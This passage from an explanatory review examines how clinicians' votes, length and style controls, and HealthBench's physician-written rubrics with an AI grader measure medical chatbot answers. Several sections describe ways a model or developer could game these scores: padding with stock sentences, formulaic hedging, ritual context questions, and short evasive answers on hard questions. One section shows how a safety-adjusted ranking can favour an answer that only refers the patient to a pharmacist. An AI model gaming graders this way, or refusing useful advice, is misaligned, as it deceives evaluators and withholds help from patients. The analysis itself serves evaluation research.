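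In the same table, the models' preference scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with their accuracy ratings among short answers, but only 0.01 among long answers. For harmlessness, the correlation was 0.25 among short answers and −0.14 among long ones. This deserves a follow-up, because clinicians may find it harder to notice mistakes in a long text and judge it by its general appearance instead, which would be the most important kind of presentation bias. But these correlations rest on about a dozen models, and the long answers may have come from different tasks. Elhassan and colleagues write that preference is negatively associated with the safety ratings for both shorter and longer questions, but their table gives no correlations by question length, and three of its four correlations by answer length are positive.

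### Are the preferred models less safe?

The study's main claim is about whole models. Elhassan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a preference score for each AI model, then compared that score with the model's failure rates. The last column shows which models clinicians also judged on electrocardiogram (ECG) images.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures (%) | Accuracy failures (%) | ECG images |
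|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0 | 18.4 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2 | 5.1 | no |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0 | 3.3 | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5 | 12.3 | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9 | 26.3 | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7 | 30.9 | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6 | 37.5 | yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2 | 6.3 | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7 | 42.0 | yes |
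| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8 | 0.0 | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8 | 0.0 | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7 | 35.4 | yes |

The paper's conclusion rests on a contrast between the most preferred model, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, and "a more conservative model", which failed in 7.2%. The table shows that the more conservative model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks second in preference. Its preference score is 0.09 below the leader's, so it should win about 48% of votes between them. A buyer who looked only at the votes would therefore think the two models almost equal and miss the large difference in their harmlessness ratings. But the contrast does not show that clinicians prefer dangerous models to cautious ones, because DeepSeek-Chat, third in preference, has the lowest harmlessness failure rate, and GPT-4o, last in preference, fails often on both scales.

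Across the 12 models, preference is almost unrelated to harmlessness failures. The figures in the paper's table give a correlation of −0.06 using preference scores and 0.11 using rank numbers, where 1 is the favourite. Neither matches the correlation of −0.61 shown on the paper's chart of preference against harmlessness failures. That number would mean that more popular models fail less often if it is based on scores, which is the opposite of what the researchers argue, or more often if it is based on rank numbers. The researchers also write that some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, which is ninth in preference, has one for accuracy (−0.09).

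Elhassan and colleagues stress that the models did not face the same tasks. The five models that clinicians judged on ECG images all have accuracy failure rates above 26%, while the other seven have rates of 18.4% or lower. ECG images are very hard for these models; 86.9% of accuracy ratings for ECG cases were failures. The two Llama models have no accuracy failures, but this may reflect a small number of ratings, since the confidence interval for Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy extends to 2.32 on a scale that ends at 2.

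Differences in tasks affect the failure rates much more than the preference scores. When clinicians vote, they compare two models' answers to the same question, but a model's failure rate can be higher just because clinicians gave it harder tasks. This could explain some of the mismatch between the two columns, even if clinicians always voted for the safer answer.

### Reversing the votes that contradict a rating

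As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician votes for answer A but rates B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the vote as a win for B. They then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Several AI models change rank, and the researchers describe those that rise as more conservative and those that fall as persuasive but clinically weaker.

The rule reverses only 4.0% to 6.1% of the 5,168 votes with full ratings. Clinicians contradicted their harmlessness rating in 4.0% of these votes and their accuracy rating in 2.1%, and the total depends on how often they contradicted both at once. Reversing so few votes can still change the order of models that are close together. For example, a model that leads another by 55 votes to 45 would trail by 49 to 51 if six of its wins were reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MedGemma and Qwen-VL Max have preference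 scores within 0.10 of each other, which corresponds to one winning at most 52.5% of votes against another. A move of one or two places among them therefore means little.

The rule corrects for presentation bias only when length or tone led a clinician to vote against their own safety judgement. It does nothing when the ratings are tied, which is when length and tone have the most influence. If the physicians in the chest-pain example rated both answers as equally accurate and harmless, the seven votes for the long answer do not contradict any rating, and that answer keeps its whole lead. The adjustment also has no term for length, which other models of votes include.

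The rule could also reward excessive caution. Suppose a patient asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. One answer gives the correct dose and main warnings, and the other only tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. A clinician might vote for the useful answer but rate the evasive one higher for harmlessness, +2 against +1, because any stated dose carries some risk. The rule would then award the vote to the evasive answer, even if the clinician had rated the useful one higher for accuracy. Refusals were rare in the MOOVE data, but a developer who knew the rule would have a reason to make them more common.

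Reversing a vote also assumes that the rating is more trustworthy than the choice. That is doubtful for accuracy, one of the scales on which the MOOVE clinicians agreed least. It is more plausible for harmlessness, and *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) gives some support for asking about safety separately. Clinicians in that study compared answers written for psychotherapy and agreed more on safety (Fleiss' kappa 0.184) than on overall preference (0.048), though both values are low. An AI grader would not be an easy substitute for clinicians, since Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found theirs less discriminating on harmlessness.

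### General scales and itemised criteria

Comparing votes with ratings would also make votes look better than they are, because the same clinician supplied both. If a clinician misses an error in a confident answer, that answer gets the vote and also a high rating for accuracy. The two judgements then agree, although presentation has influenced both. The study's contradiction rates therefore measure how consistent each clinician's votes and ratings are. Finding errors that a clinician missed both times would require an independent check of each answer's facts.

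Given these limits, the study supports a narrower claim than its title, *Preferred, Not Safer*. Clinicians who see a safety difference between two answers nearly always vote for the safer one. Often they see no difference, so their votes provide no information about safety, and a ranking that combines thousands of votes can place two models next to each other even though one fails on harmlessness more than twice as often. That is a good reason to publish failure rates with any ranking by votes, as Elhassan and colleagues recommend. How much of the longer answers' advantage was unearned remains unknown.

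The study also provides little evidence about itemised rubrics, although Elhassan and colleagues call their ratings "rubric scores". The ratings are multi-axis, like those for Med-PaLM. A completeness rating of +2 does not show which facts the clinician looked for, or whether the general advice about diet and smoking raised the rating. With a written criterion such as "tells the patient not to drive", the physician decides what counts before seeing either answer. To test whether this reduces the credit given for length, researchers would need votes, general ratings and itemised scores for the same pairs of answers, and MOOVE collected only the first two.

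## Comparing answers as if they were equally long

The safety adjustment that Elhassan and colleagues applied to MOOVE has no term for length. In a length-controlled comparison, researchers fit a statistical model that predicts each vote partly from the difference in length between the two answers, then use it to estimate how the vote would have gone if the answers had been equally long.

### Setting the length term to zero

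AlpacaEval, an automatic test of general chatbots, introduced an influential version of the method in 2024. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. An AI grader, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers at first left the grader's preference for long answers uncorrected, because people had shown similar biases on the same data. But once AlpacaEval became a public ranking, a model's developer could raise its rank by making it write longer answers.

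Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the grader's preferences with a logistic regression. Because the baseline never changes, its own terms can be left out, and the formula becomes:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ)

where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The tested model's strength is θ. The length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's is d, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The weight φ says how much length matters for this model. The last term allows for difficulty: γ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ how strongly that affects the tested model's chances. The function tanh levels off, so an answer that is longer by one standard deviation already gets 76% of the largest possible effect, and one that is longer by two gets 96%.

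To control for length, the researchers set d to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaged the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates in per cent for three of the models.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
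|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for more detail, its answers beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time without the length correction and 51.6% with it. Dubois and colleagues treat any change in score between the three prompts as a weakness of the score, but some of the remaining change may reflect real differences in quality. A model that tries to be as concise as possible will probably drop some useful content.

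The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not correct its users' votes for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that the AI grader had rewarded length more than people did. It does not show how much unearned credit people gave longer answers.

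Length control also creates a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the full ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. It predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A medical model could produce the same pattern by answering easy questions in full and hard ones with a single line telling the patient to see a doctor. The regression would then attribute part of its failure on the hard questions to length.

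Smaller gains were possible without such a trick. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reported that a small Llama model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length the researchers requested.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The research group behind Chatbot Arena carried the idea over to votes by the public. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

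P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g · z)))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here a and b are the two models' strengths, and g is the weight given to length, which is the same for every model. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference proportional, so a difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, all on a common scale.

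Comparing answers as if they were equally long can change which model wins. In an invented example, models A and B answer 1,000 medical questions, and A wins 600 votes (60%). On 500 questions the two answers are equally long, and A wins 225 votes (45%). On the other 500, A's answer is three times as long as B's, and A wins 375 votes (75%).

When the lengths are equal, z is 0 and the difference in strength, a − b, must be ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. When A's answer is three times as long, z is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. The sum a − b + 0.5g must then be ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, which gives g = 2.60. Setting z to 0 for all 1,000 questions leaves only a − b, which is −0.20, so A's length-controlled win rate is 45%. A therefore ranks above B by raw votes but below B after controlling for length. Real data contain many lengths and models, so the regression has to find the values that fit best overall.

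In LMSYS's data, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one that was a unit longer on the common scale would win 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the model, layout had more weight (0.111 for lists), probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

The ranking changed considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone would have moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, and controlling for layout alone would have moved it to 8th. Even a small weight for layout can therefore change a model's rank considerably if its layout differs from that of its rivals.

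### MedArena: style control with clinicians' votes

Stanford researchers opened MedArena, a voting site for clinicians, in March 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), clinicians verify their identity through a professional network or their US provider number, then enter their own medical questions. The site shows answers from two randomly chosen models without naming them. The clinician picks one answer, a tie or neither, and can add a reason.

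By November 2025 the researchers had 1,571 votes on 12 AI models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with five style features, whose weights appear below. A positive weight means clinicians tended to prefer the answer with more of the feature.

| Feature | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
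| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Only bold text and lists had a statistically significant effect. Stanford HAI reported that longer answers won more often in the first 1,200 votes, but length was not a significant predictor in the model that controlled for style. If MedArena scales length as Chatbot Arena does, its confidence interval for length includes the public's weight of 0.249, so clinicians could still be as susceptible to length as the public. Bold text, lists and length also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate with so few votes. This may partly explain why the estimated effects of bold text and lists had opposite signs.

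*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a clearer effect of length among AI graders. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. That study had far more judgements than MedArena, so the difference may reflect sample size as much as expertise.

Controlling for style barely changed MedArena's ranking. Of the ten models with enough votes to be ranked, only the top two swapped places. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1139 points to 1093, and GPT-4o fell from 1119 to 1110. The margins of error are around 50 points, so either model could be ahead. The researchers conclude that the ranking is stable, but some gaps between models changed more than the order did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in ninth place, gained 50 points, and its gap to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking shrank from 257 points to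 161. Gemini's expected share of the votes against Claude would drop from 81% to 72%, which would give a hospital choosing between the two less reason to pay extra for Gemini.

The ranked models were released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write differently. MedArena appears to be the only platform that collects clinicians' votes and has published a style-controlled ranking. Style control is more common in general rankings, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a version of it. The medical evidence on length control therefore comes from one set of 1,571 votes, which is too few to settle how much length matters to clinicians.

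### Limiting length before anyone grades

Researchers can also try to make the answers equally long before anyone reads them. In their comparison of replies to cancer patients, Chen and colleagues asked three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Oncology physicians then rated each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing its author.

| | Average words | Quality | Completeness | Empathy |
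|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.53 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.62 |

Claude often exceeded the limit, but GPT-4 stayed close to it and still scored half a point higher than the physicians for quality. A difference in average length therefore cannot explain GPT-4's lead. Individual pairs could still differ greatly in length, because the physicians' replies varied in length much more than the chatbots' did. A 40-word reply from a physician might have been compared with a 140-word reply from GPT-4. Among the replies by physicians, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, longer ones also tended to get higher marks for quality, so the limit did not remove the link between length and score. Limiting each chatbot reply to the length of the physician's reply to the same question would have been a better test.

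Physicians can ignore a length target too. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six senior UK diabetes specialists to answer patients' questions about readings from continuous glucose monitors, sensors that track blood sugar day and night. The suggested length was 150 to 250 words, but the specialists wrote 73 on average. An AI system based on GPT-5.1 had no word limit and averaged 211. In blinded ratings by the same specialists, who never judged their own answers, the AI system scored 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists scored 3.58.

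Because the target had failed, Guo and colleagues tried to correct for length statistically by adding word count to their regression. Word count had no significant effect on overall quality. But one specialist wrote 191 words on average, which means that the other five averaged about 49. Any estimate of how a specialist's answer would score at the AI system's length therefore depends heavily on one person, whose knowledge and manner also affected the ratings. The most useful comparison is probably on the questions assigned to that specialist, where the AI system again tended to score higher although the answers were of similar length.

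Guo and colleagues accept that length and style may still have influenced the ratings, especially for empathy. When raters gave a definite opinion about who had written an answer, they were right 87.5% of the time. Making the answers equally long would remove one clue to authorship but leave others, such as tone and layout.

Some researchers also put the limit into the grading instructions. In *MindEval* (2025), language models play therapists and an AI grader scores the conversations. The researchers told the grader to lower every score if more than 10% of a therapist's turns had over four sentences. When they also told the models to be brief, the scores returned to roughly their earlier pattern. The models seem to have been able to follow the rule without losing much of what the grader rewarded, though a physician might have noticed omissions that the grader missed. HealthBench Professional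 takes a softer approach and deducts a fixed amount for each character beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026).

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* supports writing the length limit into the question, because many questions don't indicate how long a good answer should be. This is practical for medical answers, since a clinic often knows how much text fits in a patient message. It also tests whether a model can decide what to leave out. But it changes the task. A model that does well in 60 words may still ramble without a limit, and most patients don't set one.

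The remaining option is to rewrite finished answers to the same length, much as Yang and colleagues rewrote legal texts to reverse which was longer. No published study appears to have tried this with physicians and medical answers. A good study would give each answer a short and a long form with the same clinical facts, and have different physicians grade each form. If someone had checked that the facts matched, any difference in score could come only from presentation. This check is needed because asking for a longer or shorter text changes more than its length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with its own length prompts.

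### The useful detail that goes with the length

Length control can remove credit for useful detail. In the invented example, suppose that the 500 questions with equally long answers ask for the dose of a drug, and the other 500 ask for a treatment plan for someone with several illnesses. Model A may have won 75% of the votes on treatment plans because B's answers omitted an interaction between two of the drugs. The regression would still give A a win rate of 45%, because it uses only lengths and votes. Clinicians on MedArena cited depth and detail more often than any other reason for their choices, and some of that detail was clearly useful. For example, one clinician preferred an answer because it covered what to do if the patient had psoriasis.

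LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may go together with real quality in ways its statistical model does not capture. Dubois and colleagues respond to this problem by claiming only to estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long, and they call this a simplifying assumption. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but a patient receives the answer at its actual length. An AI model that explains more when a question needs it gets no credit for doing so in a comparison that assumes equal length throughout.

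Another reply is to publish both rankings, as LMSYS does. The raw result includes all the credit given for length, and the controlled result removes the estimated effect of length, so the deserved result should lie between them, here between 45% and 60%. This is sensible, but the range depends on the estimate of length's effect, which can be too large.

Each model in a Bradley–Terry ranking already has its own strength score, so the weight for length comes mainly from comparing the same two models across questions to see whether one does better when its answer is unusually long. The correction then applies this weight to a model's general tendency to write longer answers. The two effects may differ, as they did in Lin's study of school examinations, where longer answers to the same question scored higher but the wordier family of models gained almost nothing overall. Length control would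 have lowered that family's scores even though writing more had barely helped it.

Researchers could check AlpacaEval's corrected AI grader against human votes, but they have no better set of votes for checking corrected physicians' votes. The randomised trials of length that LMSYS proposes and the rewriting study would both help. Until someone runs them with physicians, length control in medicine works best as a test of whether a ranking depends on length. If A still beats B after control, length is unlikely to be the reason, but if the order reverses, someone has to read the answers.

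### Confident wording at equal length

None of these methods corrects for a confident tone. Suppose two answers to the man with chest pain give the same advice in 30 words each, but one sounds confident and the other hesitant. Seven of ten physicians choose the confident one. The length difference z is 0, so the correction changes nothing, and the whole advantage of 0.85 goes into the confident model's strength score. A word limit has no effect either, because both answers already meet it.

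Length control could even make matters worse, because caveats make answers longer. "Take one tablet, unless you have kidney disease" is longer than "take one tablet". If voters favour the firmer answer, the careful model loses votes and then loses more credit for its longer answers. A developer could exploit this by removing warnings, which makes the text both shorter and more certain in tone.

Controlling for tone requires separate features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), adds emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to Chatbot Arena's method. Sentiment differs from confidence, however, since a gloomy answer can still be certain. Arena also notes that a positive tone may go together with better answers, and leaves other psychological aspects of style for later work.

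Confidence would be harder to control for than length, because firm wording is a fault only when it exceeds the evidence. A useful control would have to compare how certain an answer sounds with how certain it ought to be, which requires a clinical judgement about each claim. A control that treated all firm wording as style would take credit away from answers that rightly tell a patient to call an ambulance now.

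## HealthBench: physician-written criteria applied by an AI grader

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark made up of rubrics that physicians wrote for individual questions. A physician writing a rubric can decide how certain the answer should sound before any model has answered the question.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Software generated some of the conversations, and others came from people looking for requests that models handle badly. The users include patients and clinicians. Every conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test replies.

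Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the design in more detail. They work for Synduct, a company that used HealthBench to test its own medical assistant. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health, health data tasks, communication suited to the reader's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The axes only sort the criteria, so that a developer can see where a model loses points. The grader does not give an answer a general mark for completeness, for example, as it would in a multi-axis rating.

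Most HealthBench criteria apply only to the conversation physicians wrote them for. Another 34, the consensus criteria, apply to many conversations. The HealthBench Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion, and HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time.

### Points earned and points available

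Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

In Ravichandran and colleagues' version, a result below zero becomes zero. Negative criteria can lower the fraction's numerator but are not counted in its denominator, so an answer earns nothing for avoiding a fault, and an empty answer scores zero. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every avoided fault as points earned, which would give an empty answer some credit whenever the rubric has a negative criterion.

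The two answers to the man with chest pain show how the HealthBench rule works. Both give the same three instructions, and the long one adds its opening promise of complete reliability and six general points, including that chest pain has many causes. Suppose a physician had written these five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
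| Tells him not to drive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells him to rest until the crew arrives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says that his symptoms could have more than one cause | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Promises more certainty than a written reply can offer | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total, out of 25 positive points | | 20 | 19 |
| Score | | 80% | 76% |

The short answer wins narrowly because the long one loses 6 points for its opening promise. If the developer trains the model to drop that promise, the long answer rises to 25 out of 25 and beats the short one by 20 percentage points. The penalty is for false confidence, so it doesn't discourage padding. The short answer could also reach 100% by adding the five words "chest pain has many causes", a point that the long answer already makes and that earns a fifth of the available points. Most of the long answer's other extra text makes no difference to its score.

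### What itemising takes away

Five of the six general points earn no credit here. A surgeon rating comprehensiveness on a scale might have rewarded all of them together for giving a general impression of thoroughness. The rubric doesn't score that impression, and it credits a fluent style or neat layout only if a criterion names it.

HealthBench's AI grader also judges each criterion separately. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reproduces the grader's instructions. The grader receives the conversation and a single criterion, but not the criterion's point value, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of met or not met. When a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, unless the parts are only examples introduced by words such as "including". In the ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answer on incontinence,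 a good general impression may have carried over from scale to scale. Separate grading keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but persuasive writing could still affect each verdict because the grader reads the same text every time.

A rubric also gives each answer a score that does not depend on the other answer. When physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with other physicians' answers in pairs, any extra fact in the longer answer could make the shorter one look incomplete. In HealthBench, the physician decides what a complete answer needs before seeing either one, so an extra fact in one answer does not count as an omission from the other.

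Some criteria cover the order of an answer as well as its content. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids to support the blood pressure, and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Synduct's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose of clotting factor and never told the clinician to call for help. It earned 7 points and lost 10, and the total of −3 out of 25 becomes a score of zero.

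If the assistant had opened with a sentence telling the user to call for help, it would have gained 10 points and avoided the deduction, scoring 17 out of 25, or 68%. The rubric counts that omission twice, which is defensible when the patient may die of it. An answer that calls for help only after a long introduction also misses the 10 points, so the rubric penalises padding that delays an urgent instruction. A general scale for concision would not distinguish this from padding that follows the instruction.

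Three outside experts spoke well of HealthBench when it launched. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each response against physician-written criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations". Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, called HealthBench a step in the right direction because models had come close to full marks on the older multiple-choice tests. Justin Norden, who runs the healthcare AI company Qualified Health, liked that other people could use and check it. None of them discussed answer length.

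Later assessments have been more reserved about HealthBench's scope and authority. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, describe it as focused mostly on conversations with patients. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite an objection by Mutisya and others that the criteria rest on expert opinion rather than versioned clinical guidelines. This matters for presentation bias because a rubric gives points for whatever the physician listed, even a fact the patient does not need. A model that mentions such a fact earns the points under the rules, so no later check of the grading will find anything wrong.

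### Why extra sentences still pay

Under a rubric, an answer earns nothing for elegant transitions or for repeating a point that has already met a criterion. New facts, warnings and suggestions can raise the score, since each might match a criterion that the developer cannot see. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* gives the same reason for testing how its own scores respond to length.

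The incentive is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that an extra sentence meets a positive criterion worth w points that the answer has not yet met, and q the chance that it triggers a penalty of v points. With W positive points in the whole rubric, the expected change in score is:

(p × w − q × v) / W

Suppose a model adds a stock sentence about seeing a doctor if symptoms persist. The sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 2% chance of triggering a 5-point penalty. On a rubric with 25 positive points, the expected gain is (0.5 − 0.1) / 25, or 1.6 percentage points. The sentence usually won't affect the score, but a developer who cares only about the score still has reason to include it. To remove this incentive, the physicians would have to penalise the sentence as often as they reward it, assuming equal points.

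The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria do not seem to have included enough penalties for true but useless remarks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used rubrics from part of HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 28,962 (70%) described content to show and 12,218 (30%) described content to avoid. The content of the negative criteria matters more than their share of the total. Most faults that a physician would think to list are dangerous or false statements, so only a criterion aimed at excess would penalize remarks that are true but useless. The instructions to the AI grader use "Is overly verbose" as a sample negative criterion, so OpenAI had the problem in mind, but such a criterion affects only the rubrics that contain it.

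Mahmoud and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. They trained models on rubrics from the RubricHub collection, and the gains were largest on completeness and on "presence-based" criteria, which an answer meets by including something. These criteria were associated with longer answers containing more claims, and with lower ratings from AI graders that judged overall quality without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they did not use HealthBench's rubrics. Still, it suggests that rubrics favor dense lists of facts more than chatty answers.

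In a counter-example from one experiment in *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on human-written rubrics shortened a model's average answer from 683 tokens to 425. A wordy model can evidently cut a lot of text without losing points, since repetition and pleasantries earn none. Positive criteria reward added facts, but whether answers get longer overall depends on how much other text the model can cut. Developers still treat length as a problem for the benchmark. For example, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its HealthBench results both with and without a deduction for length.

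### Criteria on uncertainty and missing information

HealthBench can address false confidence, which length control cannot. A physician who thinks the evidence is weak can write criteria that award points for saying so or deduct points for a claim that goes too far. When the situation is clear, the physician can leave out such criteria or reward a firm instruction. In the chest-pain rubric, the firm instruction "call an ambulance now" earns 10 points, while the promise of complete reliability loses 6.

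But a formulaic answer can satisfy some of these criteria. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. One criterion awards 5 points for appropriate hedging, and another awards 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. Synduct's assistant received all 10 points for replying that it could not make a diagnosis from so little information, listing possible causes from dehydration to structural problems, and advising the user to see a healthcare professional.

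That reply suits this user, who gave no details. But almost the same paragraph would fit any question about a headache, even one from a user who had described a classic migraine in detail and asked what to take for it. A model that opened every answer this way would earn points wherever a rubric rewards hedging, and would lose points elsewhere only if the physician had written a criterion penalising needless caution.

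A more specific criterion is harder to meet with a stock sentence. For the man with chest pain, a model could meet the criterion "says that his symptoms could have more than one cause" with a sentence that fits any symptom. The criterion "says that only an electrocardiogram and blood tests can show whether this is a heart attack" also requires the answer to acknowledge uncertainty, but the answer must identify which uncertainty matters and what would resolve it. However, the physician must write a new criterion of this kind for each question, whereas OpenAI can apply a general criterion about hedging to many conversations.

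HealthBench also has difficulty grading questions to the user, because it grades only the final reply. A model that recommends a drug without asking about pregnancy or kidney disease may deserve to lose points, and HealthBench has a theme on missing context for such cases. But the user never responds, so a model can earn the points by asking a question without showing that it would use the answer well. A developer could try to earn these points by having the model end every reply with questions about age, medicines and allergies.

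The physicians anticipated this in at least some conversations. In one, a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is running short of oxygen. The rubric, shown by Ravichandran and colleagues, gives 5 points for a relevant response that does not seek unnecessary context, and a stock list of questions would lose those points. Other criteria in the benchmark reward asking for context, so a model can satisfy both kinds only by recognising when a question is needed.

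Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one consensus criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. Among groups of criteria, disagreement was highest for seeking context, at 30.0%, and lowest for hedging, at 19.2%.

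Physicians' disagreement also varied with the type of uncertainty in the case. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the request was ambiguous or lacked information that the user could have supplied. When the uncertainty came from medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently agree fairly easily on whether an answer has admitted what medicine does not know, but less easily on whether it should have asked for more details.

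The low figure for hedging may also reflect how common hedges are. If nearly every answer contains one, two physicians can agree that the criterion is met without having examined whether the hedge was any good. The Med-PaLM ratings had the same weakness, since raters agreed mostly because faults were rare. The wording of the criteria may also affect agreement. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, about 70% of the consensus criteria concern what an answer should do rather than whether it states a fact, and physicians disagreed slightly more where such wording was common. Words such as "appropriate" leave the grader to decide how much hedging is enough, which the rubric was supposed to settle in advance.

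### How closely the AI grader follows physicians

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the grader because physicians could not apply tens of thousands of criteria to every new model. To check the grader, OpenAI used macro-F1 to compare its verdicts with the physicians' judgements on the consensus criteria. Each verdict, "met" or "not met", has its own F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so a grader cannot do well by getting only the more common verdict right. Physicians marked 77% of the judgements as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

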